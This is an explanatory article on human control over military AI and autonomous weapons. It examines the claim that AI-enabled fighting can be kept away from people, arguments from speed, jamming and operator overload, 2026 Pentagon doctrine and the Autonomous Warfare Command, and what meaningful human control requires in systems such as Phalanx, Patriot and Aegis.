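# Human control of military AI and the claim that AI-enabled warfare can be kept apart from people

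## The claim that AI-enabled warfare can be kept apart from people

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces find targets, plan attacks and steer weapons. Some of it only advises people, while some runs inside weapons that pick out and attack targets with no further human decision once a soldier has switched them on. Governments have been discussing how much control people must keep over such weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014, but they have not agreed on a treaty. One argument for letting machines operate with less human control is the separation claim, which holds that armed forces can confine AI-enabled fighting to places, times or targets where civilians, or people in general, are not at risk.

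### A ship's gun and a jammed drone

On 30 January 2024 an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* puts the missile seconds from impact, which is consistent with the distance, since a missile flying at a little under the speed of sound covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), it can search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check for a kill by itself. If the crew left that whole sequence to the gun, nobody aboard chose the missile as a target.

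The other case is a drone test that Hudson and Khudov describe in *The war in Ukraine is spurring a revolution in drone warfare*. Over an open field in rural Ukraine, jamming cut the link between a bomb-carrying drone and its operator. Thousands of drones in this war have crashed after losing their link, but new software kept this one stable and locked on to a preselected target, and it accelerated towards the target and destroyed it. If there were a village between the drone and its target, an army truck, the truck could pull up beside a bus while the drone was crossing the village. An operator with a working video link would see the bus and could break off the attack, but the jamming would have cut the link.

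Most people will find the gun easier to accept than the drone, even though it leaves less to human choice, since a person picked the drone's target and the gun picked its own. The gun is easier to accept because of its surroundings. The missile has no crew, the sea around it is mostly empty, the sailors the gun protects are standing next to it, and so few seconds pass between detection and firing that little can change in between. The gun becomes harder to accept when those facts change. According to the U.S. Navy, the current version can also engage aircraft, helicopters and small fast boats, and those may well have people in them.

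So a good deal of the case for letting machines fire by themselves rests on who is nearby.

### Loops, autonomy and the law

Writers on the subject describe human control by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as when a pilot watches a video feed and steers a drone into a vehicle. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as a sailor can order a Phalanx to hold fire. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

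According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and on the last stretch its software selected a target without them. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. This account rests on Ukrainian officials and on specialists who examined the wreckage. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. Ukraine may also have tested drones with full authority to select and kill, according to a claim by Alexander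 Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, reported in Small Wars Journal (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the claim, and officially Ukraine fields no such weapons.

A weapon can also change categories during a single flight. The drone on the Ukrainian test field started with a human in the loop, but jamming removed the human from the loop.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. This definition follows US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as quoted in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the law of war, defines the term in nearly the same way, and its *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* also explains how such weapons work. After a person launches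 the weapon, its sensors take readings of its surroundings, and it strikes when those readings fit a general "target profile", such as the speed and radar echo of an incoming missile. The user therefore does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is.

The United Nations expert group on these weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons) has drafted a definition of them. Under its *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator set the parameters of its targets or if its users only ever destroy objects with it. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though shooting down its usual targets is harmless. The jammed drone is a borderline case, since a person had already picked what it would hit. Many of the drones that armies and journalists call AI drones are borderline in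 the same way. For example, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian model, the Tyuvik, that homes in by itself only after its operators have determined the target.

A definition does not settle what armies may do. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) urged states not to weaken or narrow the definition in the group's draft report. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the group that it was willing to join the consensus, but that it took the definition as merely descriptive and saw no requirement in the text for constant direct human control.

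Jamming matters because it is normal in a contested environment, an area where an enemy can jam communications, deny satellite navigation and attack whatever enters. The standard example is the front in Ukraine, where drones have to find their way without satellite signals. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains one method, in which a neural network compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images and works out the drone's position from landmarks such as crossroads.

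The law of war, or international humanitarian law, puts three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction means attacking only military targets, such as an ammunition truck but not a bread van. Proportionality means holding back when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, so destroying one truck would not justify bringing down the block of flats beside it. Precautions are feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting until a market has closed or calling off a strike when a bus pulls up. The ICRC holds that these rules already constrain autonomous weapons and forbid some outright, but do not address every concern.

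All three duties require information about what is around the target at the time of the attack, which a drone that has lost its communications link may lack. Separating the fighting from civilians is legally attractive because the duties towards them are easy to meet when none are within reach.

### Four ways to keep the fighting apart

The simplest version of the claim is that machines may fight at sea, high in the air, in orbit or in deserts, because few civilians live there. It can be checked against the combat record of weapons like Phalanx, and against shipping and flight records, which show how many outsiders are present when such weapons would be active. Merchant crews or airliners in the line of fire would weaken the claim, as would damage that spreads from an empty place to an inhabited one.

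In a **mapped and timed zone**, a commander sets the boundary and hours within which machines may attack. Michael Carey has proposed battlefield maps of this sort. Something similar already happens on a small scale in Ukraine. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that operators there set an area for small groups of drones to search, and software from the start-up Swarmer determines which drone attacks first and when. A zone keeps attacks away from people only if someone has checked that it is empty, it stays empty while it is open, and the weapons stay inside it. Surveys of who remained in such areas would test the first two conditions. Testing the third requires trials under jamming, because a drone that cannot determine its position may also be unable to locate the boundary.

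A limit on targets lets the weapon go where people are but restricts its target profile to military objects. The ICRC (2022) gives the strict wording, "objects that are military objectives by nature", which would include tanks and missile launchers. Error rates can show how well the weapon recognises these objects, provided that the tests included mud, camouflage and bad weather as well as clean images. A low error rate would still not mean that bystanders are safe, because a weapon can hit the right object and kill whoever is standing beside it. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had an object as its target profile, a propane tank at a petrol station, and three people died. This case does not fairly test the ICRC's version, since a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature.

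Eric Schmidt, who was chief executive of Google and chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, is the best-known advocate of the version of this claim in which robots fight at the front and people stay back. In the transcript of the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, a 2025 stage conversation, he says of future conflict that "the people are not going to be there". He imagines capitals in which "people will be drinking coffee while these wars are prosecuted" by robots. In *AI & Drones*, an interview with the magazine Noema a year later, he says that "the humans will go in last, not first", after robots have absorbed the enemy's fire and cleared the battlefield.

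These are statements about the future, and Schmidt's account of the present still includes people in danger. In the same Milken Institute conversation, he describes soldiers who spend four days at a time in tunnels under bombardment, and a missile attack on Kyiv the week before that had killed roughly 20 or 30 people. He also doesn't want machines to make the final decision. He expects people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they supervise and step in when something looks wrong. But he says that when jamming cuts the link, which also leaves nobody able to supervise the drone, every serious military will prefer a drone that finishes the attack to one that becomes useless.

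The best test of Schmidt's version of the claim would be casualty records that give the place and cause of each death. If he is right, deaths among soldiers and civilians should fall as robots take over the front, and not simply shift to the drone operators, repair crews and drivers further back. Schmidt himself calls the drone operator the most valuable target on the battlefield, which is one reason to doubt his claim.

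He also has a financial interest in the matter. The author note to the Noema interview names two of his drone ventures, White Stork and Swift Beat. The business is now called Perennial Autonomy, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) lists it among the key companies in the use of AI on the Ukrainian front. Delo.ua's *Бывший гендиректор Google инвестировал около $400 млн в Украину и miltech*, citing a Forbes Ukraine investigation, puts his spending in the country at about $400 million. That figure comes from a single unnamed entrepreneur, who did not specify whether it included humanitarian aid. In the United States, a start-up he backed was among the winners of a Pentagon drone competition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

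A company representative credits the Merops, a drone that hunts other drones, with more than 4,000 interceptions, and this use does pit machine against machine. But Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) includes a picture of the Hornet, a drone from the same company, about to hit a Russian van, which would usually have a driver. Schmidt may still be right, and he has seen more of the war than most people who write about it, but he sells products in the market he is predicting.

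### Apart from whom

"No civilians" and "no people" are different claims, and speakers often switch from one to the other without saying so. A part of the front that every villager has fled contains no civilians but may contain thousands of soldiers. The enemy may lawfully attack most of them, but not medics, soldiers who are surrendering, or those who are wounded and out of the fight. A weapon that targets a human shape with a rifle may be unable to detect that the man has dropped the rifle or can no longer stand. The duty of distinction would therefore still apply even if the fighting were completely separated from civilians.

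Limiting targets to military objects raises the same difficulty, since a tank is a military object with people inside. The ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly, including soldiers, and for a rule that other autonomous weapons be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Under the proposed rules, an autonomous weapon could still lawfully target a crewed tank.

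Sending robots in first and people last, as in Schmidt's version, keeps one's own soldiers away from the fighting. It does not by itself protect the enemy's soldiers or anyone who lives where the robots are going.

### Prediction, condition, reassurance

The same sentence about machines fighting far from people can be used in three ways. The first is as a prediction that wars will go this way. Trends in weapons and casualties can support or undermine such a prediction, but it has effects long before anyone can check it. Bächle and Bareis argue that imagined futures of autonomous weapons already drive investment, competition and policy. At the Milken Institute, Schmidt gave a forecast and, a few minutes later, advice on what the Pentagon should buy.

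Read as a condition, the claim means that autonomy is acceptable only where people, or at least civilians, are absent. The ICRC uses it this way, but also asks for limits on targets, area and duration, human supervision, and the means to switch the weapon off. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* traces a similar combination to a 2020 report by the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. An army that breaks the condition does not refute it. The relevant evidence is whether a commander can know before launch that the place is empty, whether it will still be empty when the weapon strikes, and whether a side that is losing will keep to the rule.

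The claim needs the most evidence when it is meant as a reassurance. Both the fighting and its effects would have to stay away from people, including the effects on a city after drones fight over its power station. In *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Gardels asks whether precise AI targeting will make war cleaner or just invite wider destruction. He answers by quoting Schmidt, who has seen "minimal collateral damage" from small drones used by trained operators. Schmidt's testimony is about how precisely human-operated weapons hit their targets when people are nearby, so it can't show that people will be absent when nobody is steering the weapons.

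The strict rule "We should use these weapons only where there are no civilians" very easily turns into the reassurance "These weapons are for places where there are no civilians", which sounds much the same but presupposes that somebody has checked for civilians.

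## Why armed forces want machines to decide faster than people

The gun on USS Gravely and the jammed drone in Ukraine can both complete an attack without waiting for human approval, but for different reasons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react, while the drone's operator had time but no link. A third problem, which neither case shows, arises when one person is responsible for more machines than anybody could follow. Officers and officials tend to call all three problems "speed", but they justify different amounts of machine autonomy, and people often use an argument that is sound for one to support the others.

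### Too little time before impact

A ship's radar cannot see below the horizon, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it is close. From a height h, the horizon lies at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the radius of the Earth. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one. With heights in metres, that gives 4.12√h kilometres for the radar and the same expression for the missile, and the two distances add up:

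d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) km

If a ship's radar antenna is 20 metres above the water and a missile flies at 5 metres, the radar horizon is d ≈ 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 32 seconds. These heights and speeds are illustrative. The times are upper limits on how long a ship on its own has to respond, because the radar takes a moment to confirm a contact and the crew wants to destroy the missile well before it arrives.

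Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to look at a radar track, rule out a friendly aircraft and approve firing. If one slow missile gives the ship a minute and a half, the officer has a minute to spare. One fast missile leaves about two seconds to spare. Four slow missiles arriving together need two minutes of the officer's attention, which is more time than the ship has. The short horizon therefore rules out case-by-case approval against fast missiles and salvoes, but not against a single slow missile.

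Navies can also get more warning by putting radar on aircraft. By the same formula, a radar aircraft at 3,000 metres has a view of about 235 km, which gives 13 minutes' warning of the slower missile and about four and a half minutes' warning of the faster one. The real figures would be lower, because a small missile is hard to pick out against the waves. A crew with no aircraft overhead does not get this extra warning, so the 32 seconds depend partly on what a navy has bought and where it has sent it.

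When a crew switches its gun to automatic, people still make a decision, but they make it earlier. They judge whether the gun could misidentify something else in the area as a missile, rather than judging each missile themselves. That judgement can be good at sea, when the radar picture is clear and the danger lasts a few minutes. It becomes less reliable the longer the gun stays on and the more traffic passes by.

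### A link that fails on the way

Jamming creates a different problem. In an illustrative case, a drone is flying at 25 metres per second when its operator sees an army truck on the video feed and marks it from 750 metres away. The software stores what the truck looks like, finds it in each new image and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. Engineers call this terminal guidance. Jamming then cuts the link, so the operator can't see the scene during the 30 seconds the drone still needs to reach the truck. In that time, a person on foot can walk about 40 metres and a car in town traffic can drive about 400.

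A person could keep up with everything in this attack, since half a minute is long enough to steer away. The software makes up for a missing connection, so a better connection would help but a faster computer would not. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable because a jammer cannot interrupt the signal inside it. The cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag, so it solves only part of the problem.

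The consequences of holding back also differ. If the ship's crew does not fire, sailors may die within seconds, whereas if the drone breaks off its attack, the army usually loses a cheap drone and the truck drives on. Avoiding that loss is a weak reason to let a machine continue unwatched in a single attack, but a much stronger one across a whole front. If jamming brings down seven drones in ten, an army without terminal guidance has to launch more than three times as many drones for the same number of hits. This supports Schmidt's prediction that every serious military will prefer a drone that finishes the attack.

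Someone also has to decide in advance what the drone should do once jamming cuts its link to the operator. It could land, turn back, continue to the marked truck or look for a new target. If it continues, it carries out a human choice that is slowly going out of date. If it looks for a new target, no person has chosen what it will hit. Jamming gives an army a reason to want both of these last two options, so anyone who cites jamming to defend the milder one, continuing to the truck, also gives an argument for letting the drone find its own target.

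In a disputed case from Libya, a drone may have found and attacked people without human control. The Signal's *Terminators* recounts how Libyan armed forces near Tripoli used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone with four rotors and an explosive charge, against people suspected of working with General Khalifa Haftar's militia in March 2020. A United Nations report found that the weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The Signal presents this as the first known case of killer robots sent out to track, target and kill human beings.

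The quoted wording describes what the drones could do, but leaves open whether any of them picked a target while out of contact, or whether anyone died as a result. STM, the manufacturer, has denied that the Kargu-2 selects and attacks targets without an operator. Logs from the drones or testimony from the crews that launched them could settle the matter. Until someone produces them, the case is decent evidence that armies want a weapon that needs no link to its operator, but we can learn little from it about what such a weapon does to people.

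### More decisions than operators can review

If 20 drones each need a decision from a person every two minutes, together they send 10 requests a minute. An operator who takes 30 seconds over each request can answer only two a minute. These figures are also illustrative, but small changes to them would not close the gap. If the drones keep sending requests at that rate, 80 are waiting after ten minutes, and the newest will wait 40 minutes for an answer. If the drones instead circle until they get their answers, each gets one every ten minutes, and the swarm works at a fifth of its intended pace.

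*Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, gives a real example of the same overload. Some ground stations for remotely piloted aircraft had as many as nine screens, far more than the operators could watch, and a human-factors engineer at NASA thought the extra screens were more likely to cause an error than to prevent one. A senior commander receives information from hundreds or thousands of such sources. Heins proposes software that would reduce this information to what the commander needs and perhaps make straightforward decisions automatically.

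Those are two proposals, and the overload supports the first much better than the second. An army can deal with too many requests in three ways, none of which requires a machine to fire by itself. It can hire more people, and five operators would just keep up with the 20 drones if nobody ever paused. It can have software drop the trivial requests, so that each drone asks every ten minutes and one operator is enough. Or it can ask the operator to work faster, but clearing ten requests a minute leaves one person six seconds for each, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

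Armies have an obvious reason to dislike adding operators. Swarms are attractive because they need few people. Heins puts the price of a thousand small drones at around $1.5 million. At one operator for every four drones, they would need 250 operators, whose wages would soon exceed the price of the drones. So the complaint that people cannot keep up is partly about wages, and when an army concludes that no number of operators would be enough, it is fair to ask how many it considered.

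Some attacks are more than any realistic number of operators could handle. In January 2018, thirteen drones carrying explosives attacked two Russian bases in Syria. The Russians stopped the attack, but three of the drones still exploded when they hit the ground. Heins calculates that if 1,300 drones attacked, 300 would explode at the same rate, and he expects that an attack of that size would overwhelm the defences anyway. A defender would have hundreds of decisions to make in very little time. This is the strongest argument for letting machines fire by themselves, but it only concerns shooting down drones.

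### From the cockpit to hyperwar

The military idea of gaining an advantage by deciding faster is older than AI. John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, described a pilot's thinking as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which soldiers now call the OODA loop. If two pilots are circling each other and one completes the cycle faster, the slower pilot responds to a situation that no longer exists, because his opponent has already moved. As Heins explains the idea, the faster side gains an advantage in a single engagement, in a campaign and in strategy.

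Boyd put most weight on orienting, which means making sense of what one has observed. A pilot who goes through the loop quickly with a false picture of the situation only makes mistakes sooner. Later writers on automation have tended to keep the emphasis on speed and leave out orienting. Heins, for example, argues that computers will process more information than people, faster and more accurately. The claim about accuracy is the one that needs evidence, and he supports it mainly with weather forecasting, where no opponent is trying to deceive the forecaster.

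C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes "On Hyperwar", an article by John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, then chief executive of the AI company SparkCognition. In the article, swarms of autonomous weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks without waiting for human decisions. A later summary of their views in *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) defines hyperwar as conflict so automated that it would "collapse the decision action loop" and eventually minimise human control over most decisions. In a talk that NSI summarised, Allen and Husain expected the time needed for the whole OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) to fall to nearly zero.

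The time taken by the whole loop cannot fall to nearly zero, because the last step is physical. A missile still has to fly to its target and a drone still has to cross the field. Computers can shorten the thinking, which matters a great deal when thinking takes up most of the available time and very little otherwise. Husain and Allen also write of minimising human decisions in "the vast majority of processes" that war requires. Most of those processes are tasks like supply, maintenance and sorting images. A war in which software ran all of these tasks and people approved every attack would already largely fit that description. Husain, like Schmidt, was predicting demand for what his company sold.

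Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, noted in 2017 that Chinese officers were also writing about a "battlefield singularity", a point after which human minds can no longer keep up with the pace of combat. These were the expectations of individual military thinkers and do not establish what Beijing has decided to do. China's diplomatic position is ambiguous. According to The Signal, it has called for a treaty banning the use of killer robots but not their production, and it is increasing its own production.

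### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. One sentence cites the speed of future warfare and the advances of adversaries as reasons that "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

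Other passages in the paper also favour more AI. The paper expects AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and to raise the tempo of operations. It wants commanders to use AI to support human analysis, and suggests that AI could quickly compare information from several sources to verify it. This last use has little to do with firing sooner, and might well delay an attack if the sources contradict each other.

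The same document also warns that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that the military must "avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war, whatever tool they use. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply any. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its separate policy on autonomous weapons.

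Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the controversial chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But the reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because it promises a human in the loop only for decisions that someone has classed as critical. A Phalanx in automatic mode also selects and strikes targets by itself, so the claim about autonomous strikes can be true only if the Pentagon does not count that gun as AI. That may fit the usual meaning of the term, since Phalanx is decades older than the current software, but the distinction would matter little to a sailor or an airline passenger.

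The passages of the doctrine that Bloomberg quotes are about tempo, the amount of intelligence that software can take in, and what adversaries are doing. They do not mention jamming, which is the reason for much of the autonomy on the Ukrainian front. Jamming is also the pressure that makes human monitoring impossible. An army that plans for AI to initiate attacks while people watch has to explain what happens when jamming cuts off their view.

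The doctrine fits with the Pentagon's broader policy this year. Department of War (2026), a January memorandum on AI strategy, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, summed up the policy as "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Breaking Defense reports that one of the memorandum's projects, Agent Network, covers everything from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Another, Swarm Forge, is to develop new ways of fighting with and against AI. The reporter's example of what Swarm Forge might do is defence against missiles and drone swarms.

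### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star commander. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed forces. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare for the command. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415, in which English forces using longbows beat a larger French army. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs, lead the project.

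The command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to authorise a new command of this kind. National Law Review disagrees, arguing that existing law lets the president set up the command and notify Congress within 60 days, as happened with Space Command in 2019. Even then, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants might need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted a rival version with more limited purchasing powers.

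Money is a further obstacle. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the new command's start-up funds are to come from a budget bill whose passage is in doubt. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* later reported that the chair of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion defence version of such a bill "is not going to happen", though he thought about $100 billion might pass. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the annual defence bill was also shaky.

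Hegseth's stated reason for the command is that the Pentagon buys equipment too slowly, not that people decide too slowly in combat. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said of Pentagon purchasing, as quoted in Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He concludes from Ukraine that an army must be able to change its drones quickly. A force could replace its drones every month and still have a person approve every attack. There is a strong case for "speed" in this fourth sense, but it has no bearing on how long an operator should have to look at a target.

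The new way of buying could still push weapons towards autonomy. West and Strasiser wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk. In heavy jamming, a drone that finishes its attacks unaided will score more hits than one that breaks off when it loses contact. If evaluators measure performance only by hits, they will choose the first drone every time, without anybody deciding to give up human control. They could avoid this by also counting wrong targets and dead civilians, but these are much harder to count, particularly when nobody was watching at the moment of impact.

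The Pentagon has so far delivered more defensive systems than offensive ones. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems sent to US forces in the Middle East this year, against some 1,300 attack drones. These figures overstate the emphasis on defence, since one attack drone may cost far more than one counter-drone device, and they do not show how much any of these systems does on its own. The plans also go well beyond defence. Under an Army order that National Law Review describes, units are to receive "autonomous fires" (artillery and missiles) and autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028.

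### Who sets the tempo

The case for machine decisions is strongest when something is flying towards you. The enemy has set the time of arrival, and waiting may kill the people you are responsible for. Speed and direction also help identify an incoming weapon, although aircraft carrying people also fly towards ships.

Suppose a missile launcher stops, fires and drives away within ten minutes, and an army needs 20 minutes to hit it after spotting it. The army will hit empty ground. Suppose also that 15 of those 20 minutes are spent passing information between headquarters, four and a half on the flight of the army's own missile, and half a minute on an officer's approval. If software cuts the time spent passing information to one minute, the total falls to six minutes, and the army can hit the launcher with the officer still approving the strike. Removing the officer as well would save another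 30 seconds. These numbers are invented, and approval may take far longer in a real army, for instance when it has to go up through several ranks. But anyone who wants to remove the person should first show how much of the delay the person causes.

The argument from speed is very weak for targets such as bridges, factories and headquarters. They will be in the same place next week, so the attacker can choose when to strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the Iran war, announced that they had struck 5,500 targets there, in an update that CSET's *Beyond Targeting* cites. If one analyst had spent two hours checking each target, the work would have taken 11,000 hours, or one working week for 275 people. The United States has the staff to do that. Not all of the targets were fixed, and proper checking may take longer than two hours, but even ten times the work could be done with more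 people or more time. Defence Industry Europe reports that Cooper said AI sped up work that used to take hours or days, while people kept the final decision to strike. If he is right, most of the time was saved before the approval stage. However, he was describing his own operation, and the report doesn't include how long each approval took.

Critics fear that those approvals are becoming a formality. At a hearing in Washington in September, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The worst known error of the Iran war was a strike on an elementary school in the city of Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Bloomberg article. Neither the school nor the base could move, so whoever ordered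 the strike chose its timing. Some targeting experts quoted in the article think more AI would help, for example by automatically comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to look at. That seems right, and such checks would be most useful to an army willing to wait for the results.

The standard argument is that the enemy's speed leaves no choice. Heins argues that if an adversary automates killing to act faster than US forces can react, the United States must do the same "or risk losing the engagement". He begins his paper with an 1893 battle in southern Africa, in which 300 colonial police with five machine guns fought off thousands of Matabele warriors, killing about 2,000 and losing five men. The battle shows what happens to the side without the new weapon. But it is an odd illustration of the need to replace the person operating the weapon, because the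 police won with guns that fired faster and were still aimed by men.

The argument that a force must match its enemy's speed is correct for interception, because a defender facing 1,300 drones cannot have a person check each one. It also has some force in a duel between launchers, where the slower side loses equipment that it cannot replace. It has much less force for fixed targets. A bridge does not disappear any sooner because the enemy picks its own targets in ten seconds, and an armed force can respond to the enemy's tempo with better air defences, decoys and more analysts. A side that destroys a hundred bridges a day may beat one that destroys ten, but that is a reason to add analysts and missiles before reducing the role of people.

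The reply also depends on a forecast of what adversaries will do. Heins, writing in 2018, worried about what America's adversaries might do, and eight years later the targeting doctrine cited their progress as a reason for going further. Chinese planners can read the doctrine, or at least Bloomberg's account of it, and draw the same conclusion about the United States. Each side then automates because the other might, and their machines could escalate a clash before anyone can stop it. A good test would be a battle that one side lost because its people took too long to approve attacks, and where quicker staff work would not have prevented the loss. The Iran war does not provide one, since the side with far more AI was also stronger in almost every other way.

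Heins recommends beginning with defensive weapons. He expects the public to accept them more easily and says they would help develop the technology for offensive weapons in case the United States needs them. An army that took this advice would earn trust in its software by shooting down missiles over open water, where the enemy's attack determines how much time there is to decide. It could then use the same software to attack places where people would have had time to examine the target.

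## What human control amounts to when decisions take seconds

A person can press the button that launches a weapon and still have very little control over the attack. The campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for what such a person should have, according to E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, and diplomats have disagreed about what it means ever since. The United Nations expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human Command*). Most definitions ask for trained users, a weapon that behaves predictably, a chance to intervene and someone who is accountable for the result. For the person at the controls during an attack, this means having information that does not come from the machine, time to weigh it, authority to refuse,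 and a working way to stop the weapon.

### What an operator needs

Suppose a radar screen shows a symbol that means "enemy missile". An operator who has only the screen has to decide whether to believe the symbol without being able to check it. A second screen showing the same radar data might reassure her, but to check the symbol she would need independent information, such as from a call to a nearby airfield that is expecting an aircraft.

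She also needs enough time to make the call and think about the answer. Her authority to refuse depends on more than the written rules. She may not feel free to refuse if her instructors have taught her to trust the machine and her commander will want to know why she held fire. If she refuses, her command has to get to the weapon before it reaches the target.

| Position of the person | Independent information | Time | Refusal | Stopping the weapon |
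|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Possible, if she has another source | Until the chance to fire passes | She refuses by doing nothing | Easy before launch; needs a link afterwards |
| On the loop | Possible, but she usually watches more targets | Until the machine fires | She has to act to refuse | Needs a working override or link |
| Out of the loop | Only before activation | Only before activation | Only before activation | Impossible in time |

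Moving a person from "in" to "on" the loop reduces human control more than the small change in wording suggests, because it reverses what happens when she is unsure. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes both arrangements in the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator who hesitates for too long therefore prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode and permits it in automatic mode, even if she sees the same screen and has the same doubts.

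### Aegis and the decision made beforehand

Aegis is the combat system that connects radar and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it, along with Phalanx and Patriot, among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The commander controls such a weapon mostly by defining those conditions.

Paul Scharre, who helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, describes the settings of Aegis in his book *Army of None* (2018). A crew gives Aegis rules, called doctrine statements, about which objects to treat as threats and how to respond. One rule, with invented numbers, might cover anything that approaches from the north, below 100 metres, at more than 250 metres per second, without identifying itself as friendly. In the more manual settings, Aegis prepares the shot but a person has to act before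 a missile leaves the ship. In the setting called Auto-Special, Aegis fires at whatever fits the rule unless someone stops it.

If the captain activates this rule at 9:00 and a missile appears at 9:40, nobody may have time to judge it. But at 9:00 she can check airline routes, ask where friendly helicopters will be and decide to leave out the southern sector. She has independent information, time and full authority, which is more than an officer with ten seconds to approve a shot has. She can't know that a friendly jet with a broken transponder will take an unplanned route home at 9:30. Her control is over a category of objects, and its quality depends on how well that category matches the traffic that turns up.

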